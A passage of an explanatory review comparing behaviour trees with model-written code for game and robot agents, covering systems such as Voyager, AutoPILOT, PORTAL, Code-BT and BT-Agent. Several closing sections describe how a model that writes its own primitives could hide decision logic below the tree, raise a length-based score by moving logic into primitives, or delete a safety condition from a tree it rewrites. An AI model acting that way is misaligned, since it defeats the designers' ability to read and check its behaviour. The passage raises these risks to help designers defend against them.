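| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |

AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion were designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. Voyager's lead over them is therefore weak evidence about the value of writing code.

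The versions of Voyager with one part removed or replaced are more informative. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 93%, because the character attempted some tasks long before it was ready. Removing the second GPT-4's check cut the number by 73%. Removing the skill library made little difference to the first tools, but the agent then tended to stop making progress later. The library also helped when Wang and colleagues moved the character to a new world and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task, compared with 11 successes and 26 to 36 rounds without it.

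All of these versions wrote only JavaScript, so Voyager shows that code can work well in Minecraft, but not how much of its success came from the format. GPT-4 still called functions that didn't exist, as Codex had a year earlier. It also proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword.

### Programs for StarCraft and other games

In Voyager, the model wrote a new program for each task. For a short battle, it can write one program beforehand that handles the whole fight. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach to Solving SMAC Task*, did this for a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a system called LLM-SMAC. It uses the open model DeepSeek-V2.5 in three roles:

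- A planner chooses tactics, such as having every unit attack the weakest enemy, and decides when to use each one.
- A coder turns the plan into a Python script, which the software tests in ten simulated battles.
- A critic reads the script and the results, or the error message if the script crashed, and sends the work back to the planner or the coder.

The scripts are structured like decision trees, with conditions that lead to actions, but they can also perform calculations. In one early script, units under attack retreated from the nearest enemy and got stuck at the edge of the map. After several revisions, the script calculated a new retreat direction during the battle.

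The final scripts won all ten test battles on 14 of the 15 reported maps and six of ten on the other. The coder needed between 2 and 31 rounds per map. Ten battles are a small test, since a script that wins 75% of the time would win ten in a row about 6% of the time. Some scripts also worked on similar maps without changes. One written for three units against four enemies also worked against three or five.

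Deng and colleagues call the scripts interpretable because they state the conditions for each action and include comments. They did not test whether anyone could predict the units' actions by reading the scripts.

A script that wins every test battle can still have weaknesses the tests missed. In *RL-LLM-DT*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such weaknesses in scripts for a computer version of curling. A language model wrote a decision tree in Python, and the researchers trained a neural network solely to beat it. When the network won, the language model analyzed the lost games and revised the tree. This continued until training exposed no more weaknesses or the language model could not improve the tree further. The final program ranked first of 34 on a public competition site.

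Unlike many of the people in Siu and colleagues' study, the trained opponent keeps searching for ways to beat the program. Researchers could also use it against a behaviour tree.

*From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models write code for a wider range of games. Its 29 tasks included puzzles, small versions of Atari games, steering a spaceship, and 12 board and card games. In each task, a model wrote a program, the software ran it, and the model revised it using the score or the error message.

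Between 58% and 95% of the Python programs ran, depending on the model, but some that ran still failed at their task. No program reliably stopped the spaceship at its target. Every maze generator written by Google's Gemini Pro ran, but most of the mazes had no path from start to finish.

The board and card games used Java and a specialised library that the models had probably rarely seen in training. The models only had to write a function that estimates how good a position is, and an existing search algorithm chose the moves. Even so, only 14% to 48% of attempts produced working code, depending on the model. In the card game Sushi Go!, the prompt called one kind of card `Maki`, but the models usually wrote `MAKI`, probably because Java programmers write such names in capitals. Constrained decoding with a list of permitted names would prevent this mistake. The best function clearly beat a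 simple standard player in only half of these games.

Eberhardinger and colleagues point out that older methods for generating game programs needed a DSL designed for each game. Those methods searched through possible programs without a language model, and a full programming language made the search too large to be feasible. With language models, researchers no longer need a DSL to make the search feasible. The study did not test whether a language model plays better when it writes in Python than in a DSL.

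### What current agents send to the game

Voyager depended on the Mineflayer library, which gives programs direct access to the game's state. Few games have such a library. Many newer agents look at the screen and press keys or move the mouse, as a person would, so the same software can play many games.

The *AutoPILOT* paper (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the interfaces of 14 game agents and similar systems, including AutoPILOT itself. In Voyager, Code as Policies, AutoHarness and AutoPILOT, the model writes a program that controls the agent. A fifth system does this in part. None of the 14 has the model write a behaviour tree, but the comparison leaves out PORTAL, which does.

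In most current agents, the model sends one action per call. For example, in VISTA, a system from October 2026, the model receives the screen, keeps notes, can look back at earlier screens, and replies with one key press or mouse action. This structured format is close to a JSON tool call. With VISTA, an existing model got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that advance only when the player acts.

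VISTA does much worse when the game doesn't pause during model calls. On GameWorld, the set of browser games that Qiu and colleagues also used, it completed 84.1% of tasks when the game paused for each call and 42.9% when the game kept running. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, took a median of 6.1 seconds per call, so a bullet that was far away when the model saw the screen may hit before the model responds.

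AutoPILOT adds two options to the single action:

- A macro is a list of actions that the software sends one after another without looking at the screen. It is a structured plan with no conditions.
- A controller is a short Python program that reads the screen and keeps acting for up to two minutes without calling the model. It runs in a sandbox with no network access.

In one spaceship game, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a controller that found its ship and the enemy's bullets by their colours, moved away from nearby bullets and kept firing. A controller can act about every 0.4 seconds, or about 15 times during one model call. The model takes over again when the controller finishes or signals that it needs help, when the game offers a choice, or when the screen changes completely.

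Zhao and colleagues tested AutoPILOT on 120 browser games. In 40 of these, which they call hostile, a player who does nothing soon loses health, a life or the game. The table shows how often GPT-6.1 Sol won for each type of output it could send, with the games running continuously.

| What the model could send | All 120 games | The 40 hostile games |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, with VISTA | 38.3% | 16.7% |
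| Single actions, with AutoPILOT's prompt | 45.8% | 22.5% |
| Single actions and macros | 64.7% | 50.8% |
| Single actions and controllers | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| All three | 68.6% | 62.5% |

This is one of the few experiments that test the same model on the same games with both structured plans and free-form code. Across all the games, macros did almost as well as controllers. Most of the improvement over VISTA therefore came from letting one call produce many actions, which either format can do. In another test, Zhao and colleagues stopped the controllers from reading the screen while they ran, and the agent still won 78 games, compared with 83 when they could read it.

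Controllers had a larger advantage in the hostile games, where it helps to react to what is on the screen. With only 40 games, chance may explain part of the difference. A macro is also a very weak structured plan, because it can't check anything before it acts. A behaviour tree could check for a nearby bullet at every tick, if it included a condition that detects one. The experiment didn't include a tree, so it doesn't show whether one would have closed the gap.

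Even with the games paused, AutoPILOT won 73.1% and VISTA won 56.1%. The gap was partly due to a limit of 100 model calls per game for each agent, which VISTA often reached before it finished. With 300 calls, VISTA won 55.0% of the games that were not paused, at a cost of $5.28 per game. AutoPILOT cost $0.89 per game with the standard limit.

Even with a fast model, VISTA wins fewer games when they don't pause. Zhao and colleagues simulated different writing speeds on the 80 games that keep moving when the player does nothing. At 200 tokens per second, VISTA won 38.8% of them, compared with 57.5% when the games paused. AutoPILOT won 55.0% at 10 tokens per second, because a slow model delays the start of its program but doesn't slow it once it is running.

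Writing code during play, however, often fails at first. In the hostile games, AutoPILOT won only 11.7% of the time without losing first, not much more than VISTA's 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, its success rate rose to 54.2%, because the model could improve its program after each loss. That suits an agent that can practise, but a game opponent has to play well the first time a customer meets it, so a studio would have to let the model practise before release.

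### Typed commands that grow into a tree

Like the work on the Codex character, research on behaviour trees for games began with players typing commands. A behaviour tree normally stays the same throughout a game, but a player may want to change a character's orders at any moment. *Game Agent Driven by Free-Form Text Command* (Ito and Takahashi, 2024) proposed the behaviour branch, a tree fragment that the software attaches while the game is running. They tested it in a fighting game modelled on Pokémon.

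The software tracks the character's place in the behaviour branch instead of starting from the root at every tick, and it normally uses each node once. An action node makes the character do something until another node takes over. A condition node leads to a different node when its condition becomes true. Control nodes can repeat other nodes or make them wait.

When the player types a command, a language model turns it into a new fragment. The way the fragment begins determines how the software attaches it.

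| New fragment begins with | What the character does |
|---|---|
| An action | Switches to it at once |
| A condition | Carries on while the software checks the condition in every frame |
| "Then" and an action | Does the action after the current one or, if the last fragment ended in a condition, when that condition becomes true |

A player can build a small rule in three steps without seeing a tree. Suppose the player types "move left", "if the opponent comes close", and "then hit it with your tail". The character starts moving at the first command and keeps moving after the second. The third command attaches the tail attack to the condition, so the character attacks when the opponent comes near.

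The model, Code Llama 34B, writes each fragment as a Python list. This list is a structured plan only if the software parses it instead of running it as code.

Ito and Takahashi collected commands from four people, used some to develop the prompt and nodes, and tested the system on 36 other commands. Every command produced a valid fragment, and they judged the character's behaviour good in 31 cases (86%). When a player typed "Escape", the character went to meet the opponent, but "Escape from opponent" worked. "The same action" could not work, because no node could look up what the character had done before. The opponent stood still during the test, which made fighting easier than usual.

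Each command took about two seconds to reach the character, but Ito and Takahashi wanted a delay of less than 0.4 seconds. In *A Game Agents Battle Driven by Free-Form Text Commands Using Code-Generation LLM* (2024), they presented a version in which two players fight each other. The average delay was 1.8 seconds, half of it from the model. The game pauses while a player types so that fast typists don't have an advantage. They had not yet evaluated this version.

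### How PORTAL writes a tree

PORTAL avoids this delay by having the model write the whole tree before the match. Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent built it for Yuan Meng Star, a platform where players make their own games. Players publish so many new games there that training a separate neural network to play each one would be impractical.

PORTAL works as follows:

1. Someone describes a tactic in ordinary language. The prompt also contains a description of the game, the available nodes and the rules of PORTAL's DSL.
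2. The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, writes a behaviour tree one level at a time, starting from the root, and explains its choices as it goes.
3. If the tree breaks the rules of the DSL, the software sends it back to the model with a list of the errors.
4. The software turns the tree into an executable policy, which plays the game.
5. The software records measurements such as kills and deaths and describes them in words for the model. A second model, which can analyse video, watches the match on an overhead map and comments on the tactics.
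6. The first model revises the tree. The software can test several trees at once and keep the best ones for the next round.
7. The software exports the finished tree as a JSON file, which the game server loads.

A short tree in this style might be:

```
selector:
    sequence:
        condition: has_enemy_in_view
        task: shoot nearest_enemy
    task: move_to objective
```

PORTAL calls an action a `task`. Each task or condition is a primitive that carries out a fixed rule or, for some tasks, runs a small neural network. For `move_to`, researchers can train a network solely to reach a given place and avoid obstacles. The language model determines when the character moves and its destination, and the network controls how it gets there.

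This split lets a simple tree control complicated movement, but it limits what a reader can learn from the tree. Someone who reads `move_to objective` knows where the character is going, but not whether it will run across open ground or stay behind a wall.

During the match, the game runs only the tree and the small networks, so the character never waits for the language model. Xu and colleagues cite StarCraft II agents that did call a language model during play and took up to seven hours per match.

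The LLM-SMAC scripts avoid the delay just as well, because the model writes them before the battle. Xu and colleagues also propose a small network that would switch between finished trees during play, but they report no results for it.

The JSON file is practical for a game company because a server can load a new tree without anyone recompiling the game or retraining the networks. Xu and colleagues write that a designer can describe a change and test it within minutes. A server could also load a new Python script without a recompile, but the company would then have to limit what the script can do.

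### How strong PORTAL's evidence is

PORTAL's full title refers to thousands of games, but Xu and colleagues show results from only a few. They say that copyright prevented them from showing more and that wider tests inside the company gave consistent results, but outsiders can't check this.

The clearest measurement comes from two runs in which PORTAL tried to improve only the time between kills. In both, the trees as a group came close to the best possible score over several rounds. The best tree scored about the same in every round, so the revisions seem to have improved the weaker trees more than the best one. A game company needs only one good tree, and might have found it in the first round by generating several and testing them.

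In another experiment, the video model rated the trees on five aspects of play, such as teamwork and control of the map, and all five ratings rose. But the same model's comments had guided the revisions, so the ratings may have risen partly because the trees had come to match what that model rates highly. Win rates against a fixed set of opponents, or ratings from human players, would be better evidence that the characters had improved.

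Xu and colleagues did not compare PORTAL with a model that writes code for the same games. They also did not test whether designers can read the trees or get the changes they want. They describe the trees as readable, and a small tree in this DSL probably is, but they don't report how large the finished trees were.

Recent research on models that write behaviour trees seems to have moved mostly to robots. All the systems listed in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) are for robots, although that is to be expected in a robotics paper.

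### An experiment that could compare the formats

Voyager and PORTAL are probably the best-known examples of the two formats in games, but their results can't show which format is better because the systems differ in almost every other way.

| | Voyager | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Minecraft | Player-made shooter games |
| Model | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder |
| Primitives | Mineflayer functions and the model's saved programs | Fixed rules and small neural networks |
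| Goal | Discover as many items as possible | Fight well, alone or in a team |
| When the model writes | During the game, task by task | Before the match |

A fair experiment would keep all of these the same and have the model write policies in three formats:

- a behaviour tree made from the primitives;
- Python that can call only those primitives, with a syntax check to enforce the limit;
- Python that can also read the positions and speeds of everything in the game.

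If the tree and the limited Python did equally well, the layout of the policy would matter little. If only the third format did better, its advantage would come from calculating with positions and speeds. A designer might then get the same benefit by adding a primitive to the tree, such as one that aims ahead of a running enemy.

The prompt should include an equally good example for each format, since a single example made a big difference in Ratnayake and colleagues' robot study. The model should also get equal attempts and feedback in each format. The final matches should use levels and opponents that weren't used during revision, and they should be judged by whether the character wins, not by a score that the revisions were meant to raise.

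The experiment would also need many separately written policies. Suppose one format wins 50% of its matches and another wins 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

independent results for each format. Playing 384 matches with one tree would measure only how good that tree is. The researchers could have the model write 384 policies in each format and play one match with each, or write fewer and play several matches with each, as long as their analysis treats matches by the same policy as related.

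Running 384 games per format is realistic. Zhao and colleagues ran 360 games with GPT-6.1 Sol in their main test of AutoPILOT, and at $0.89 per game, 384 games would cost about $340. Most of the work would probably be writing primitives that suit both trees and programs.

Researchers could also use the same policies to test how easy each format is to read and edit. They could choose a tree and a program that behave identically, show each to a different group of designers, and ask the designers to predict what the character will do in situations they haven't seen. They could then ask for a specific change, such as making the character retreat earlier, and check in the game whether the designers had made that change and nothing else.

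## Designs that combine a structured plan with code

Researchers have combined behaviour trees with code in three main ways, which differ in what the model writes and what people prepare beforehand.

| What the model writes | What the software runs | What people prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | A behaviour tree built from the Python | The primitives |
| One choice at a time | Behaviour trees that already exist | The trees and the primitives |
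| A tree and the primitives beneath it | The tree and the primitives | The tree language and the functions that control the robot |

### Writing Python but running a tree

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Code-BT*, had a model write Python that no interpreter ever runs. Their software turns it into a behaviour tree instead:

1. The model receives a task and a library of functions, each with a name and a description. It picks the conditions and actions it needs.
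2. It arranges them in Python over several rounds. One round may cover only part of the task, such as fetching a brush before cleaning a pool.
3. The software checks each block of code. The only control structures allowed are nested `if` statements with `else` and `not`, and a block can return only true or false. If the model breaks a rule, it receives an error message and tries again.
4. A parser converts the Python into a tree in XML. Calls become leaves, functions that the model defined become subtrees, and nested `if` statements become sequences and selectors.

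In this style, the model might write part of the guard's policy like this:

```python
def take_cover():
    if low_health():
        if retreat():
            return True
        else:
            return False
    else:
        return False
```

The parser would turn it into a sequence of `low_health` and `retreat`, which is the upper branch of the guard's tree. It turns `if not` into a selector, as in "if the guard has not taken cover, attack".

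The agent runs only the tree, so it keeps the limits of a structured plan. The permitted Python is about as small as the subset that the syntax allowlist left for the guard. The model can write in a familiar notation but can't use loops or arithmetic. The Python also has no equivalent of the "running" status, so a reader would expect `retreat` to finish before anything else happens, although a reactive tree can interrupt it. People should therefore read the tree to predict what the robot will do.

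Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated everyday activities. For comparison, they tried three prompts that asked a model to reason before answering. With each prompt, the model either wrote the XML directly or wrote code first and then converted it to XML itself. The table shows how many tasks passed, using the best of the three prompts in each case.

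| Model | Code-BT | XML written directly | Code converted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 21 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19 | 12 | 5 |

Code-BT did best with every model, but much of the benefit came from ordinary software that checked the code and converted it reliably. When the models wrote code and also converted it to XML themselves, three of the four did worse than when they wrote XML directly. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing only the parser in Code-BT with a model, after which DeepSeek completed ten fewer tasks and GPT-4o seven fewer. Removing the error messages lowered their totals by ten and twelve, respectively.

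The pass rates are also weaker evidence than a robot trial, because a simulator based on a language model assessed whether each tree worked, and the library functions needed only names and descriptions. The test therefore shows only whether a plan seems plausible. When another model scored the trees out of 100 for qualities such as logic and readability, Code-BT's trees had no consistent advantage.

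### Why a model might write better Python than XML

Zhang and colleagues think the models had seen a great deal of Python in training and few behaviour trees. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-Bench*, found that models struggle with domain-specific languages. They tested seven models on 18 of these languages, including the XML format of BehaviorTree.CPP, without giving the models examples. On average, 31.4% of the outputs had valid syntax and only 11.6% did what the task required. But *DSL-Bench* left out the strongest commercial models and did not test the models on the same tasks in Python.

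Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QUASAR*, had the same difficulty with a language they had designed for agents. The language lets independent tool calls run in parallel and lets the user approve several at once. Models struggled to write it directly, so they instead wrote a restricted form of Python, which a compiler converted. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary Python, at 71.4% compared with 71.8% on questions about pictures and 63.4% compared with 64.5% on the AgentDojo tasks. Letting the model correct errors found by the compiler raised the restricted version's AgentDojo figure to 67.7%.

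A model can do better in an unfamiliar language than in Python if the language's design suits the task. *Anka* (2025) introduced a language for processing data in which each operation has only one correct form. Claude 3.5 Haiku had never seen the language, but after reading a description in the prompt it solved 95.8% of 100 tasks, compared with 91.2% in Python. Ayoughi and Nejati (2026) found in *DSL or Code?* that models did about as well in AMPL, an established language for optimisation problems, as in Python, and sometimes better.

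Newer models may also need less help writing trees. In the tests by Salfity and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always wrote a valid tree on the first attempt, without writing Python first. Converting from Python is probably most useful when the model is small or the tree format is obscure.

### Choosing a skill while a tree controls it

Code-BT has the model write a whole tree. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues gave the model a smaller job. It chooses one skill and its arguments at a time, and each skill is a behaviour tree that it can't change. A simplified tree for driving to an object might be:

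```
reactive sequence:
    condition: not_cancelled
    condition: within_time_limit
    condition: position_known
    action: drive_to_object
```

The software checks all three conditions at every tick. If the robot loses track of its position halfway, `position_known` fails and the robot stops. The software then reports the failed condition to the model, which can try something else.

The main advantage is speed, because the software can stop the robot without waiting for the model. Hübel and colleagues put the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, with a 9-billion-parameter model running on board. They interrupted it nine times while it was moving, for example by simulating a nearly empty battery. The software set the commanded speed to zero after a median of 19 milliseconds, although the robot took longer to come to rest. After interruptions that allowed the robot to continue, the model's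 next action came 3.2 to 3.9 seconds later, and a robot that had to wait that long to stop could have hit something.

Spot completed 11 of 15 trials across five tasks, including finding a screwdriver and reading a display. An operator had to approve its movements. In one task, it found and photographed the display but misread the small clock faces on it.

Hübel and colleagues also ran 161 tasks in a text version of the environment. They compared BT-Agent with ReAct, which reasons and then writes a text command, and with an agent that writes Python programs. All the agents had the same skills and checks.

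| Model size | BT-Agent | ReAct | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 51.6% | 41.4% | 1.7% |
| 9 billion parameters | 54.7% | 49.7% | 17.8% |
| 27 billion parameters | 62.9% | 62.9% | 36.2% |

BT-Agent's lead doesn't measure what the trees contributed to safety, because the other agents had the same checks. Most of the lead seems to come from how the model gave its commands. When Hübel and colleagues replaced BT-Agent's structured tool calls with text commands, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 58.0% to 44.3%. Leaving out the details of why a skill had failed lowered success by 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. The trees helped provide those details, since they show which condition failed.

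Text tasks are also easier than physical ones. Hübel and colleagues repeated 39 tasks in a simulator with cameras and movement, and only 57.3% of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded there.

Python's low scores don't show that programs are always worse. The models were small, and Hübel and colleagues had adapted the programming agent from a system for robot arms. They also tested robot-arm tasks, where the agents shared skills that didn't run as trees. Wiping a surface took 101 calls in a regular pattern. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the programming agent could write these calls as a loop and succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, while BT-Agent ran out of time in all 20. Restacking three cubes meant responding to the order in which they were stacked, and BT-Agent succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 for the programming agent. A designer could therefore put a long, regular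 movement inside one skill and let the model choose between skills.

As with other fixed lists of primitives, someone has to write a new skill for anything BT-Agent can't already do.

### Filling in the blanks of a fixed tree

Wake and Wagle's SharedKV-BT leaves the model even less to decide. People write the whole tree, including the order of the stages. For sorting groceries, the stages are picking up an object, moving it and putting it down. At each stage, the software gives the model a few fields to fill in, such as the skill and the object, and lists the possible answers.

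The model doesn't write an answer. For each option *c*, made up of *m* tokens, the software calculates how readily the model would have written it:

s(c) = (1/m) Σ log P(token | situation, field, earlier tokens of c)

It then picks the option with the highest score. Averaging stops short names from winning just because they have fewer tokens. The software processes the description of the situation once and reuses it for every option, so a decision took 100 to 134 milliseconds. Writing the answer under a mask took 286 to 414 milliseconds, although some of that difference came from a slow implementation of the mask.

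The shorter lists made single choices more accurate and also helped the robot complete the whole task in simulation. It sorted all four objects in 18 of 30 runs when the model saw only the options for the current stage, and in none when the model saw every option. With every option listed, the model picked up an object and then kept choosing to pick something up instead of moving the object to its bin, and the tree could reject those choices but not correct them.

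The short lists weren't sufficient, though. With the same short lists, the same model also failed all 30 runs when it wrote its answers under a mask, because it always chose the ordinary grasp, even for objects that needed a different one. The order of the options also mattered. Across seven orders, the short lists gave between 90 and 113 correct choices out of 120, and the full list gave between 14 and 90. The main experiment's order gave the best result in both cases, so a designer should test several orders.

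The model also doesn't determine when a stage is complete. The robot completed 102 of 120 simulated runs across four robot-arm tasks. The model reported completion eight times, and the software rejected seven of those reports because the simulator showed that the work wasn't done. But a simulator provides the exact position of every object, while a real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors.

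In this design, reading the tree shows the order of the stages and everything the model could choose. The model has so little freedom that somebody has to write a new tree for every kind of task.

### Writing the tree and its primitives

A model that writes its own primitives can also determine how much of the behaviour appears in the tree. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, by Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, measured this with Playful, a language for describing robot behaviour.

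A Playful program has two layers. The upper layer is a short script whose statements each pair an action with a condition, such as looking at a ball once the robot has seen it. Together, the statements form a behaviour tree. The software evaluates them all continuously, and their order doesn't matter. If two actions need the robot's head at the same time, the one with the higher priority runs. The lower layer consists of Python primitives that read sensors, move the robot and calculate the conditions and priorities.

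Berenz and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write both layers for Pepper, a humanoid robot. It received a description of Playful, a tutorial and a list of the robot's basic functions, but no ready-made primitives. They asked for two behaviours:

- A greeter looks for people, waves and goes towards them without straying too far from its post. It recharges when its battery is low.
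- A guardian patrols around a place and kindly stops people from approaching it.

The agent produced working versions of both in one pass. But in early trials it had often put the decisions in the Python layer, where somebody reading the script wouldn't see them, so an expert wrote a page of guidelines. Under these guidelines, the script must describe the behaviour fully enough that nobody needs to read the Python to understand it. Safety rules must be visible in the script, names must be general and describe actions, and the agent should reuse existing primitives.

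Berenz and colleagues then counted the pieces of logic in each layer, adding the two behaviours together.

| Where the logic is | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Script: conditions for starting an action | 20 | 16 |
| Script: priorities | 56 | 20 |
| Script: changes of mode | 0 | 4 |
| Python: conditions that affect behaviour | 11 | 24 |
| Python: reading or writing stored values | 8 | 17 |
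| Script total divided by Python total | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The guidelines raised the ratio of logic in the script to logic in the Python layer from 1.0 to 4.0. Most of the extra logic in the script consists of priorities. Excluding priorities, each version of the script has 20 pieces of logic, and the ratio rises only from about 0.5 to 1.1. The guidelines still cut the logic in the Python layer by more than half, from 41 pieces to 19. Someone reading only the script would miss less than before, but would still not see 11 conditions that affect behaviour.

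The guidelines also led to more code reuse. In the guardian, 61% of the Python came from the greeter, compared with 15% without guidelines. The agent wrote 144 new lines instead of 263, so a reviewer would have less to check.

The agent also built the greeter step by step over six requests, adding rules such as returning to the charger. Each new version worked without much restructuring.

This study covers only one robot, two simple behaviours and one model. Another attempt with the same prompt could have given different counts. When Juhasz and Pfister gave Claude Opus 5 one prompt eight times, the programs ranged from 568 to 922 lines. Berenz and colleagues also describe the scripts as easy to understand, but they didn't test this on readers. The script with guidelines has nearly twice as much logic, so it may take longer to read even though it tells the reader more.

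### A tree with one leaf

Suppose a model may write both the guard's tree and the primitives. It could produce this:

```
action: win_the_fight
```

This is a valid tree, and it's much shorter than the original eight lines. If the model can add `win_the_fight` to the list of primitives, the validator accepts it. A table of every case has only two rows, because the action either fails or doesn't. But the tree doesn't show whether or when the guard retreats. That logic is in the Python beneath, so the designer still has to read free-form code.

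A tree with several leaves can mislead in the same way. In an early version of their experiment, Juhasz and Pfister had Opus 5 write a tree node for each of several ideas from research papers. When the model saw only a paper's citation, it tended to write a complete navigation program instead. They removed the paper's idea from one of these programs, and the robot still reached its goal by a nearly direct route. The idea had little effect on the robot's route, but a reader of the tree would have thought the node was there because of it.

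Scoring trees by their length makes this problem worse. The tree editor BETR-GUI deducts points for large trees, which is reasonable because people wrote its primitives. A model that can write its own primitives could improve its score by moving logic from the tree into them.

### What the designer has to settle

The tree's primitives have to be small enough for readers to learn something useful from it. Colledanchise and Ögren suggest using a single leaf when the parts of a behaviour always occur together in the same way, and splitting the behaviour up if other branches could use the parts or the robot may need to repeat one. In their example, a robot picks up an object, assembles it and puts it down. If these steps are one action and the finished object slips from the gripper, the robot tries to assemble it again. By the same reasoning, `retreat` can be one leaf, but `win_the_fight` can't,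 because the guard has to check its health between shots.

A plan can be split into too many small nodes. The robot developers surveyed by Ghzouli and colleagues most often chose the level of detail based on what kept the tree simple and what they could reuse. One of them preferred a few high-level nodes and put shared code in ordinary functions instead of separate nodes. Some primitives, such as PORTAL's small neural networks, can't be split into readable parts, so people have to judge them by testing.

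The name of a primitive should match what it does, but even a good name leaves questions open. Colledanchise and Ögren point out that a tree doesn't show when an action returns success. If a door is already unlocked, `unlock_door` might succeed at once, or it might turn the key again and fail. They recommend putting the condition for success next to the action. For the guard, that could be:

```
selector:
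    condition: in_cover
    action: retreat
```

Now a reader can see what `retreat` is supposed to achieve. The tree also checks whether the guard is in cover instead of relying on the status the action returns. The check only works if the model didn't also write a faulty `in_cover`.

Safety conditions belong in the tree for the same reason. To stop the guard from shooting in the infirmary, the designer could write:

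```
sequence:
    condition: not_in_infirmary
    condition: enemy_visible
    action: shoot
```

If the rule were only inside `shoot`, nobody reading the tree would know about it. But a model that rewrites the tree could delete a condition that appears only in the tree. The designer can have the validator reject any tree in which `shoot` lacks the condition, or keep the rule in both places. BT-Agent avoids the problem because the model can't edit the trees that contain its checks.

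A visible rule is also easier to correct. Colledanchise and Ögren give another example of chattering, in which a robot may work only while its battery is above 20% and so keeps switching between working and charging. Anyone who sees the 20% threshold in the behavior tree can work out the cause and change the rule so that the robot charges fully before it starts work again.

A reviewer of a new primitive should test whether the agent still completes its whole task, as well as checking the primitive's return values and what its code can access. In a later version of Juhasz and Pfister's experiment, two nodes meant to reduce collisions did so by making the robot barely move, and with one of them the robot never reached its goal.

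The reviewer should also choose what new code is compared with. When Juhasz and Pfister had Opus 5 add ideas from papers to an existing program, each idea came with a prediction, such as fewer collisions than some simpler method. Of the 60 predictions, 43 held in comparison with the method the model had named, but only 10 held in comparison with the program that the new code replaced. In all 10 of those cases, the robot reached its goal less often.
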